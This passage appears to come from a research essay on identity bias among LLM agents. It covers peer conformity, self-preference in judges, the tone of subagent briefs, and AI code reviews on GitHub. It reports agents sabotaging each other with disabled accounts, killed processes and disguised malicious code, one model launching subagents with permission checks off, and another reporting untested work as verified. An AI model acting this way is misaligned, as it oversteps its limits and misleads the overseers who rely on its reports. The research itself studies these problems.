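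conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight given to peer − weight given to self)] ÷ total belief

The first bracket is about the answers and the second is about who gave them. If the agent can't tell which answer is its own, it has to give both the same weight, and the second bracket becomes zero. Running the debate with and without labels therefore isolates it:

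identity bias = gap with labels − gap without labels

A positive score means the model favors its peer's answer, and a negative score means it favors its own. On a set of medical exam questions with labels showing whose answer was whose, Qwen 2.5 32B switched to its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without the labels, it switched 51.2% of the time and kept its own answer 48.8% of the time, a gap of 0.024. The identity bias is the difference between the two gaps, 0.584, which is nearly all of the original gap.

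Choi and colleagues tested five open-weight models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the model leaned towards its peer over itself. Both exceptions came from Mistral 7B. The peers were copies of the same model, so these results only cover the distinction between self and other, and they might differ for peers from another model family.

The deference did some harm. When Qwen 2.5 32B had the right medical answer and its peer had a wrong one, hiding the labels made it 64% less likely to switch to a wrong answer. When the peer was right and Qwen was wrong, hiding them made Qwen only 15% less likely to switch to the right answer. Even so, the accuracy of the group's final answers hardly changed across the experiments.

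Some of the effect may come from the instructions. The labelled version always put the agent's own answer first, then asked for an update based on "other agents' opinions". The unlabelled version dropped that wording and shuffled the order. A model that just followed the instruction, or favoured whatever it read last, would look more deferential in the labelled version than in the unlabelled one.

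Several peers who agree are more persuasive than one. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models first answered alone and were then told that their peers all agreed on a different, wrong answer. On average, they abandoned a correct answer 22.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of the time when they had to recall a fact unprompted.

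In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that models were swayed more by unanimous wrong peers than by unanimous correct ones. They gave four older open-weight models the answers of six simulated peers. The models dropped a correct answer 15.6% of the time when the peers were split, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of the difference is probably that the questions a model gets wrong at first are harder. The models also varied widely. Qwen 2.5 7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers to unanimous wrong peers, while Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4%.

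The peers in that experiment had human first names, so the result shows deference to a majority, not specifically to other AI models. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models give more weight to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to answers from other language models.

Commercial models also move towards their peers. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, had teams of three agents score political statements from −2 to +2, read each other's scores and reasoning, and score again. With model names hidden, agents moved towards the other two by an average of 0.57 points in an all-GPT-5.2 team, 0.43 in an all-Gemini 2.5 Flash team and 0.21 in an all-Claude Sonnet 4.6 team. Showing the names changed these averages by less than 0.1, and agents in a team that mixed the three families moved slightly less when names were shown. None of these changes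 was statistically significant. The agents seem to have been responding to what their peers wrote, or simply to the disagreement.

None of these experiments let the models test a peer's answer, as a coding agent can by running the code. They show how easily words alone can change a model's answer, and a lead agent that has test results may be harder to persuade.

### Peers from another family

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, provide the closest evidence for the complaint that models distrust outsiders. They showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled and 6.9% of the time when they were labelled "GPT". When the peers were labelled as members of the model's own family, the rate was 16.4%, but the increase over unlabelled peers was too uneven across models to be statistically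 significant.

So the same wrong answer was about half as persuasive when it came from another family. Ignoring a wrong answer is the right thing to do, but the models hadn't checked it. They discounted it because of the label, and they would presumably discount a right answer too. One result supports this. When a single peer from the other group gave the correct answer, the models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time compared with 16.7% without the dissenter. (These two figures are averages over several kinds of group, including humans and AIs.)

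GPT's reputation can't be the main reason. Soffer and colleagues also assigned models to a meaningless "Group Blue", and a wrong majority from "Group Green" persuaded them only 4.2% of the time.

Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the effect. They followed unlabelled wrong peers 6.7% of the time and outsiders 5.6% of the time, not a clear difference. Since many current models reason before they answer, the bias may be weaker in everyday use. But Chae and colleagues set their judges to high reasoning effort wherever the model allowed it, and the labels still changed the scores.

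Labels showing each agent's model family can also slow a group down. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several open-weight families into games where they had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. Agents split into factions along family lines in every setting when they could see the labels, and never when they couldn't. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions formed along the false labels, mostly regardless of the real models. Colour names split the groups as well as family names did. Groups with visible labels took 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

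No candidate in this game is better than any other, so a label is one of the few things an agent can base its vote on, and taking sides by label isn't necessarily prejudice. A more informative test used difficult science questions, where the group had to elect a leader whose answer would count for everyone. Factions formed again, and groups with labels needed 15% to 31% more rounds and were about 10% less likely to get the answer right.

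### How to blind a judge

Blinding a judge or reviewer takes more than deleting a name from the prompt. For two competing patches, it would go roughly like this:

1. Remove the models' names wherever they appear, including filenames, code comments, branch names and the signatures that coding agents add to their changes.
2. Remove tell-tale formatting. Run both patches through the same code formatter, and put any accompanying notes into one fixed template.
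3. Give the patches neutral labels in random order, or have the judge compare them in both orders.
4. Keep the list of who wrote what somewhere the judge can't read it.

It is easy to hide some names and miss others. In Dietrich's system, a fact-checking model sent the agents its findings with its name attached, so that name stayed visible even when the names in the agents' exchanges were hidden. Dietrich argues that such partial blinding can make a biased system look fair. The measured differences are too noisy to establish that, but hiding every name takes little effort.

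The second step can introduce its own bias. Chae and colleagues chose Claude Haiku 4.5 to make the research proposals uniform because it wasn't one of the judges, but it belongs to the same family as one of them. A rewriter from a family with no models among the judges or competitors would be safer.

A lead agent is harder to blind than a judge because it usually knows which model it gave the job to. In the cache example, Fable itself sent the bug to Sol. To hide the author, the software around the agents would have to choose the subagent and return the patch without the model's name. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend a similar setup, where the coordinating software keeps the model names for routing and audits and the agents see only what the task requires.

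Even careful blinding leaves the style of the work, and a judge may recognise its own style or simply prefer it. Popov mentions favourite words, em-dashes and cadence as traces that are hard to remove. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise such traces. Their judges compared a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long text. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. The change had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so it hadn't simply made the answer worse. Restyling computer programs without changing what they did also helped.

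Going further, by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers were in its own style, increased its preference for its own wrong answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that with the differences in style gone, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. A judge may also paraphrase an argument badly when it disagrees with it, which could explain why *Beyond the Surface* found less bias when a third model did the rewriting. But if the judge thinks the wrong answer is right, hiding the author can't help, because the judge would make the same mistake about another model's work.

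## Claude's manner toward subagents and Anthropic's self-preference test

Anthropic has reported that its staff noticed one Claude model being curt with the subagents it gave work to. The company also tests whether Claude models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude produced it. Neither the staff's remarks nor the test measures how often Claude re-checks another model's work, so anyone who cites them as evidence of over-checking is making an inference.

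### "Disrespectful" subagent briefs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its April report on the new model's abilities and safety, was the company's first system card to include a section of staff impressions. Some internal users thought the model seemed "disrespectful" when it assigned tasks to subagents. Its commands could come across as "shouty" or dismissive. In some cases it also appeared to underestimate the subagents, explaining trivial things at length while leaving out context they needed.

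This evidence is anecdotal. Anthropic doesn't report how many briefs were curt or how other models compare, and it warns that the impressions may not hold in other settings. It suggests that short orders may simply be an efficient way to instruct a subagent, but it still wanted to monitor the habit in case it had wider effects on the model's behaviour.

The passage doesn't name the model the subagents ran on, but it was probably a Claude model, since most of the observations come from coding work inside Anthropic. If so, Mythos Preview was curt with Claude models, and the finding isn't evidence of how it treats a competitor's models.

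When staff asked Mythos Preview about these exchanges, it could describe the problem. In one case, while debugging a faulty multi-agent system, it had written that one helper "died" and that another "might die the same way". It said this was accurate but "the emotional register is off". It also suspected that its own prompt, which told a helper that speed mattered because it might die, had triggered the behaviour it was investigating. Anthropic took this as a sign of self-awareness and adaptability. It is weaker evidence about motive, because a model can notice that its prompts sound harsh without knowing why it wrote them. Anthropic also warns that Mythos Preview tends to give overly neat accounts of its own habits.

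People also complained about missing context, because Mythos Preview's notes in code often referred to details a human reader wouldn't have. Asked to describe its own habits, the model wrote, "I'm modelling a reader who already knows what I know". It could therefore have left things out of subagents' briefs without having a low opinion of them. The overexplaining is harder to explain this way, since a writer who assumes a well-informed reader should also skip the trivial points.

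The same part of the card praises how Mythos Preview handled a subagent's mistake. When the subagent returned incorrect information, the model noticed, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed the cause instead of simply running the subagent again. In code review, testers saw the model catch bugs that other capable models had missed and repair them rather than just flag them. Repairing bugs is riskier than flagging them, because the model also occasionally changed how existing code behaved in ways that weren't obvious, which can cause regressions.

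Later cards contain little follow-up on the model's manner. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, which scored warmth and condescension toward the user but not toward other agents. Anthropic lists multi-agent work among the audit's blind spots, because the model running each session also plays the other agents and may not do so realistically. The card's summary also reports that, in very rare cases, Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with their permission checks switched off, which is closer to too little caution than too much.

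### How Anthropic tests for self-preference

Anthropic often has Claude models grade the behaviour of other Claude models, including in its safety audits. It worries that a judge might go easy on a transcript because it recognises the work of a fellow Claude. This is roughly the reverse of the users' complaint, but the same test bears on both. In the version Anthropic described in April, it works like this:

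1. A small Claude model produces synthetic transcripts of an AI agent doing a job. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions.
2. The judge reads a transcript and a note saying that either Claude or another frontier model produced it.
3. The judge scores how safely the agent behaved.
4. The researchers compare the scores for the two notes.

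The result is a difference on a ten-point scale:

self-preference = (average score when told "Claude") − (average score when told "another frontier model")

If the judge gives a set of transcripts an average of 3.1 under Claude's name and 3.0 under the other name, the result is 0.1. The transcripts are the same under both names, so their quality can't explain the gap. A small model that was not one of the judges wrote them, so no judge was grading its own work.

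Anthropic ran the test in four variants and found that the bias in some older models grew when the system prompt reminded them that they were Claude. These are the results from three system cards:

| Judge | Card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 | Measurable favouritism |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | April 2026 | Under 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
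| Mythos Preview, an earlier version | April 2026 | Under 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | No significant bias |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Clear bias of 0.1 points |

The June results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which also mentions that Claude Opus 4.7 had shown the bias. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on self-preference.

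In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias, but it also called the magnitude quite low. "Clear" seems to mean that Anthropic could distinguish the effect from zero. In April, the company had described a bias of up to 0.2 points in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as "very marginal".

A bias of 0.1 points would rarely change what a lead agent does. If Claude accepted any patch it scored at 7 or above, marking rivals' patches down by 0.1 would lead it to reject only those it would otherwise have scored between 7.0 and 7.1. But individual scores can shift by more than the average, as they did when Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked texts in Popov's filename experiment.

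The test also doesn't show whether a gap of 0.1 means that Claude is lenient with Claude or harsh on others, because Anthropic compares two labels and reports no score for transcripts without one. Chae and colleagues compared labeled scores with blind ones, and their results suggest leniency, at least in Opus 4.7, the model in which Anthropic had noticed the bias. Their experiment, which is roughly equivalent to Anthropic's test, also covered other companies' models. For GPT-5.5, the results suggested harshness toward others instead.

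Another limitation is that a Claude model wrote all of the transcripts, at least in the April version. A judge that recognised Claude's style might ignore a note attributing the work to another company, which would make the measured bias too small. The test also concerns safe conduct, and a judge could be fair about whether an agent misled its user but still be biased about whether a rival's code works.

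### Claude agents as peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported several experiments on groups of Claude agents. The agents cooperated well when one could use another like a tool, sending it a clear request and getting a result back. They did much worse as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A lead agent's relationship with its subagents is mostly the tool-like kind, but some of the failures among peers resemble distrust.

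In one experiment with conflicting instructions, three copies of the same model each had to move a shared program from Python to a different language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. With every model tested, each copy soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing its work. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

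Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some agents worked out that the others were simply following different orders, and they apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

The agents correctly noticed that something was undoing their work, but they blamed a peer's intentions for a problem that came from the instructions. A lead agent could make the same mistake by blaming a subagent for a bad patch when the fault was in the subagent's brief.

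In other experiments, agents were too trusting. In one, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have found the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody told it that any scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

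Groups of agents also had trouble listening to a peer who knew something the rest didn't. Groups of four had to choose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among individual agents. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

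Anthropic points out that these two problems need opposite fixes. An agent that doubted its peers more would be better at resisting the lying scout but worse at accepting the decisive fact from the one colleague who has it. Similarly, telling a lead agent to trust its subagents more would save some pointless re-tests but let through more wrong answers, unless the lead could tell which results needed rechecking.

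Some agents that seem to avoid each other may just be avoiding conflicting edits. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game together. Agents on the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but most of their proposed changes never made it into the final program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high success rate with real sharing of code. Working separately was a reasonable way for Mythos Preview agents to avoid conflicts, so a record of who edited which file isn't enough to show that they distrusted each other's code.

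In one experiment, Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on each finding. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. In the areas both covered, the number of tokens per flaw was similar, so reviewing each other's findings doesn't seem to have made the group much less efficient. Anthropic doesn't separately report how many tokens the reviews used or how many valid findings the reviewers rejected.

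The study shows that Claude agents can treat copies of themselves as enemies. Every agent in it was a Claude model, so it can't show whether Claude is more suspicious of GPT or Gemini than of other Claude models.

### Condescension toward users

Users also complain about Claude's tone toward people. In response to a complaint on the forum Hacker News that Claude Opus 5.5 was condescending, micjm ran a blind comparison of agents' closing messages. micjm treated each verdict by the automated rater, Jev, as a match and calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should be judged more condescending in about 64% of their comparisons. Of the 12 models, Opus 5.5 had the highest condescension rating and GPT-6.2 Sol the lowest.

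The ratings show which model is more condescending, but not whether any of them is very condescending. When micjm let the rater answer "neither", the rater gave that answer 95% of the time. The first version forced a choice on every pair, so it could produce a clear ranking from differences most readers might never notice.

Models with higher condescension ratings also tended to rank higher on the site's main leaderboard, which reflects whose work users prefer. The correlation was 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 5% of the time (p = 0.052). micjm thinks the relationship "looks real", but the sample has only 12 models, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.86. That interval may be too narrow, because models from the same company probably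 resemble each other and so aren't fully independent.

micjm considered three explanations: the rater might mistake confidence for condescension, voters might like being condescended to, or smarter models might condescend more. The separate confidence ratings did not rise with leaderboard position, which makes a simple mix-up less likely. The other two explanations remain possible.

The ranking covers only messages to users, and a model may well use a different tone with a subagent. Some internal users of Mythos Preview described its personal advice as warm, while others found its subagent briefs dismissive.

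micjm's method would work on those briefs, though. A researcher could have the same lead agent delegate the same jobs to a Claude subagent and a GPT subagent, remove the names and ask a rater which brief was more dismissive. That would show whether the lead's tone depends on the other model's family.

### From a curt brief to a second check

Nobody has measured both the tone of a lead's briefs and the number of checks it then makes in the same set of jobs. It is therefore untested whether a low opinion of subagents makes Claude both rude to them and likely to check their work repeatedly. A correlation between tone and checking wouldn't establish this either. If stronger models tend to sound more condescending, as micjm's results hint, they may also have good reason to check the weaker models they delegate to, so condescension and checking would occur together without one causing the other.

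Some of Anthropic's examples also show a Claude model checking far too little, which fits badly with the idea of a model that can't stop checking. In the June card, Anthropic lists five of Mythos 5's shortcomings compared with human researchers. Three of them were reporting a production release as healthy without enough verification, saying it had tested something end to end when it hadn't, and announcing a security problem based on a test it never ran. These concern Mythos 5's own claims, so it might still be stricter with a subagent.

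A poor brief can also cause extra checking in a simpler way, without any contempt. In the cache bug example, suppose Fable tells Sol to fix the wrong results, run ALL the tests and touch nothing else. Fable explains at length how to run the tests but accidentally leaves out the fact that two companies can have users with the same number. Sol reasonably guesses that the cached results are out of date and makes them expire sooner. The tests pass because none of them involves two companies. Fable has already identified the real problem, so it spots the mistake, sends the patch back and reads the next one line by line.

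Sol failed a simple job because of the brief, but neither Fable nor an outside observer notices this. Fable thinks it sensible to check Sol's next patch more closely, which looks like distrust to the observer.

This makes it harder to decide how much checking is justified. As an invented example, suppose Sol fails 6% of these jobs when it gets a full brief and 18% when it gets Fable's. Fable sees 18 failures in every 100 jobs and checks accordingly, but 12 of those failures come from its own briefs. A fair judge would still mark the failed patches as failures, so even an unbiased score would make Sol look worse than it is. Adding a sentence or two of context would take far less work than reading every patch twice.

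The same brief might do more harm to a subagent from another model family. In its August study, Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choices without coordination. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to their branch, a separate working copy of the code. A Claude subagent may therefore fill the gaps in a Claude lead's brief with the assumptions the lead had in mind, while a GPT subagent fills them with different but equally reasonable ones. The GPT subagent would then fail more often, and the lead would check it more, even if the lead had no bias against GPT. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by giving the lead's original brief and a fuller version to subagents from both families. If the GPT subagent's extra failures disappeared with the fuller brief, missing context would be the cause.

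It is less clear whether the harsh tone does any damage by itself. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, unlike earlier models, showed no aversion to tasks presented in a cold or contemptuous way. But that finding is about task preferences, and a model might dislike a rude brief and still do the job equally well. The best evidence that tone matters is Mythos Preview's suspicion about its "you might die" prompt, which is only the model's guess about a single case. Telling a subagent that it may not survive long could plausibly make it rush, and rushed work needs more checking.

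Missing context is the easier problem to fix. Anthropic found that prompting could correct Mythos Preview's terse writing, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models. If Fable 5.2 also writes clearer briefs for its subagents, they should return fewer bad patches, and it should have less reason to re-check the good ones.

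## AI reviewers on GitHub: do they comment more on another company's code?

Public evidence suggests that AI reviewers on GitHub don't comment more on another company's code. Of the four reviewers with enough data to compare, three wrote more comments on code from their own product than on code from other products, and the fourth wrote about the same number on both. A bias against other products' code should have led to more comments on that code. But the figures come from everyday use, where the reviewers mostly saw different code, so they don't show that the reviewers are fair either.

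The comments are on pull requests, which are proposals to change a software project. People and AI tools can comment on a pull request, often on particular lines, before the project's maintainers merge or reject the changes.

### Finding the AI-written pull requests

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, started with 4.56 million pull requests, made between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, that bore some trace of a coding agent. Often the only trace was a branch name beginning with, say, "codex/", which any user can type. They discarded those requests and kept the 2.83 million with firmer evidence. These either contained text that the agent inserts, such as the line in which Claude Code lists Claude as a co-author, or came from an account that only the agent's maker controls.

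They then looked for the same kinds of signature among the reviews and found at least one AI review on 248,641 of the requests, or 8.8%. The reviewer was the same product as the author on 208,145 of these, as when Copilot reviews Copilot's code, and a different product on 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 requests that had both kinds of review. This method misses agents that leave no signature, so the counts are minimums.

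This is how many comments each reviewer left per pull request:

| Reviewer | Other products' code | Its own product's code | Difference | Size of Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% | 0.15 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% | 0.27 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | −2% | 0.02 |

Claude is missing because Claude Code reviewed its own pull requests only 10 times. The study therefore can't test the complaint that Claude is too hard on GPT's code. The data also end before the first Claude Fable model came out.

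Cliff's delta compares whole distributions instead of averages. If one pull request is picked at random from each group, delta is the probability that the first has more comments minus the probability that it has fewer. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to have more comments, and 1 means every request in one group has more than every request in the other. By the usual convention, a delta under 0.147 in size is negligible and one from 0.147 to 0.33 is small. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb give the size of each delta but not its sign.

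The averages can differ by 58% despite such a small delta because a few pull requests attract a great many comments. Suppose 95 of every 100 Copilot-written requests got as many comments from Copilot as other products' requests did, and the other five got about 17 more each. The average would rise by 0.86, which is Copilot's whole gap. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found this kind of long tail in the data. The gap therefore comes mostly from a minority of heavily discussed requests, whereas a general tendency to comment more on one product's code would probably show up across more of them.

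### Different products, different code

CodeRabbit, a dedicated review tool, is a useful comparison because it writes no pull requests in this dataset, so it has no code of its own to favour. It labels its comments by type. The first column below is Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's comment totals divided by the number of pull requests CodeRabbit reviewed. The other columns are shares of those comments, leaving out automated diagnostics, replies and a few smaller types.

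| Author | Comments per request | Potential issue | Refactoring | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12.2 | 42.0% | 35.0% | 7.8% |
| Cursor | 9.9 | 34.9% | 33.5% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI Codex | 3.1 | 29.9% | 29.2% | 20.5% |
| Copilot | 2.6 | 49.0% | 10.5% | 12.9% |

A reviewer with no stake left almost five times as many comments on a Claude Code pull request as on a Copilot one. That difference is far larger than the 58% to 65% gaps in the main table, so ordinary differences between products' pull requests could easily create gaps as large as those in the table, or hide a real bias.

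CodeRabbit flagged roughly 5.1 potential issues per pull request in Claude Code's code and 1.3 in Copilot's. Potential issues made up a larger share of its comments on Copilot's code (49%, compared with 42% for Claude Code's), but that share doesn't show whose code had more issues flagged per pull request.

Size probably explains some of this. In a sample of merged requests from Python projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Claude's requests changed many more lines than Codex's or Copilot's, with deltas of about 0.5. Over a third of the comments on Claude Code's work suggest refactoring (restructuring code that already works), compared with only a tenth of those on Copilot's, and the reason for this is less clear. Claude Code may write code that works but is awkwardly organised. Its users may also give it bigger jobs, or work on projects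 where CodeRabbit has stricter settings. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't match the requests on size, programming language or project, and the labels are CodeRabbit's own, so they draw no conclusion about quality.

### Copilot and Codex

The "other products" in the main table are mostly a single product. Of the pull requests from other products, about 86% of those Copilot reviewed came from Codex, and about 87% of those Codex reviewed came from Copilot. Copilot's row therefore mostly compares Copilot's code with Codex's, so the result depends partly on whether one product's code gets more comments from every reviewer.

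Copilot's reviewer comments more on another company's code. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) counted comments on 33,549 agent-written pull requests made up to August 2025. Averaged over types of task, people left 1.31 comments on each Copilot request and 0.05 on each Codex request. The size of the changes doesn't explain the difference, since *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* also found that Copilot's merged requests were discussed much more than Codex's, with a negligible difference in lines changed.

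Some of those human comments are instructions to the agent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 26% of people's review comments on AI-written pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing test. On human-written pull requests in the same projects, the figure was under 2%. A product whose users give it instructions in the pull request will collect more comments than one whose users finish instructing it before they open the request, even if the code is equally good.

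If Copilot's code attracts more comments from every reviewer, Codex should also comment more on Copilot's code than on its own. It hardly does. Combining the two reviewers gives a rough way to separate the effect of the code from the effect of reviewing one's own product:

own-product effect = ½ × [(Copilot on Copilot − Copilot on others) + (Codex on Codex − Codex on others)]

Anything that makes Copilot's code get more comments raises the first difference and lowers the second, so it cancels out when the two are added. The table's figures give ½ × (0.86 − 0.02) = 0.42 extra comments on a reviewer's own product. Subtracting the second difference instead gives 0.44, the extra comments that Copilot's code gets from either reviewer.

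This calculation treats "others" as if it meant only the rival product. It also assumes that the two reviewers respond equally to whatever is different about Copilot's code, and that they saw similar requests. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the calculation suggests that the tendency of Copilot's code to attract comments explains only about half of Copilot's gap.

### Reviews that may be replies

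The other half may have little to do with reviewing, because coding agents often answer comments on their own pull requests. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that when a person reviewed agent-written code, about two thirds of the conversations continued past the person's opening comments, with the agent joining in. One ran to 16 turns, partly because the agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't.

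Each of those replies comes from the author's own account. A method that identifies reviewers by account or signature could therefore count the replies as the product reviewing its own code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't say whether they excluded them. If they didn't, a few long conversations would produce the pattern they found, with higher averages for a product's own code and nearly all of the excess in the tail. Anyone with the raw data could check this by counting only the comments that open a thread.

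### Products and model families

The study compares products, and a product can run on models from several companies. In Copilot's built-in critic, for example, a GPT model may be checking Claude's code. A "same-product" Copilot review may also involve two model families, and a "cross-product" review of Codex's code by Copilot may be one GPT model reviewing another's code. GitHub's public records rarely show which model was running. The study also counts Google's two tools, Jules and Gemini Code Assist, as different products, but this affects only 117 requests.

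These results don't contradict the scoring experiments in which GPT-5 overlooked many more failures in its own code than in other models' code. A model that overlooks its own mistakes should leave fewer comments on its own work, and three of these reviewers left more. But the researchers in the GitHub study couldn't determine the model or which programs were broken, both of which were known in the scoring experiments.

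### Is a long review an over-review?

Whether a reviewer checks too much depends on what the checking costs and what harm it prevents, and a comment count measures neither. A remark about a variable's name counts as much as a warning that customers can see each other's data.

It also doesn't show whether the comments are right. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had answered. The developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because the comment was wrong, redundant or out of scope. The rest led to discussion. The true rejection rate could be lower, because fewer than a tenth of CodeRabbit's comments got any answer, and a developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying.

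In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to rate how relevant 7,416 bot comments were to the code. Pull requests with more comments tended to have lower average relevance and take longer to merge. Both correlations were weak, about 0.2 in size, and a difficult change could easily cause both the delay and the comments. This is some evidence that heavily commented requests include padding, but it doesn't justify treating every comment after, say, the third as waste.

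The number of comments doesn't track the number of tokens a review uses, either. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran a team of four reviewing agents and one fixing agent on 465 AI-written pull requests, once with each of three models. They scored the surrounding code from 1 to 10 on CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is to maintain, sold by the company where Borg works. For pull requests of equal size, each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. Reviewers of messy code took more turns and read more than reviewers of clean code, but left no more comments. The number of changed lines had the largest effect on token use. They estimate that doubling it raised token use by roughly 25% to 50%, depending on the model.

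A reviewer can also do a lot of checking without writing anything. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of AI-written requests in popular projects, but they note that a maintainer may have read the code without commenting. An AI reviewer that ran the full test suite three times and approved the change would add little or nothing to the comment count. Users complain about this kind of checking most, and GitHub comments are a poor measure of it.

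### A randomised version

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment in which known models review functionally equivalent pull requests without knowing who wrote them. With a few additions, it could settle most of what their data leave open:

1. Choose a few hundred tasks from real projects and have a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model each write a patch for every task, using the same tools and instructions.
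2. Run hidden tests on the patches, plant known bugs in half of the correct ones, and balance the three writers' patches for size and for the kind of bug.
3. Put all the patches through the same formatter. Randomly label each copy with its real author, a false author or none.
4. Have each of the three models review every patch several times in fresh sessions, with the same tools and token limit, and without seeing any earlier comments.
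5. Record the real bugs found, the false alarms, the tests run and the tokens spent, along with the number of comments.

Every reviewer sees every patch, so a writer whose code is harder to review affects all three reviewers. The calculation used above for Copilot and Codex would then be sound for each pair of families. Comparing labelled with unlabelled copies would show how much of any bias comes from the author's name. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' fixed pipeline shows that running identical reviews on hundreds of requests is practical.

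The correct patches would give the most direct measure of over-review. They contain no bugs, so if a reviewer spends 30% more tokens on GPT's correct patches than on Claude's equally long and readable ones, the extra tokens are wasted. The planted bugs would expose a reviewer that approves everything. Even a smaller version, with Claude and Codex reviewing each other's work on fixed tasks, would remove the biggest problem with the GitHub data, which is that no two reviewers read the same code.

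## Claude and Codex reviewing each other: a controlled test

Programs written by OpenAI's Codex worked far more often after Claude reviewed them, but programs written by Claude worked less often after Codex reviewed them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving both models the same drafts to review, which wasn't possible with the GitHub data. The result could arise without bias if Codex is the weaker reviewer, and the prompt didn't tell either model whose code it was reading.

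### Six ways to pair two models

Xiang and colleagues used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each of which asks for one Python program that must pass hidden tests. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, both at high reasoning effort. Each model drafted a solution to every problem alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's.

The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It was told to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then return a final program, either the original or an improved version. That program replaced the draft with no further input from the writer.

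| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate | Failures fixed | Correct drafts broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.226 | 86.2 s |
| Codex | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.190 | 38.5 s |
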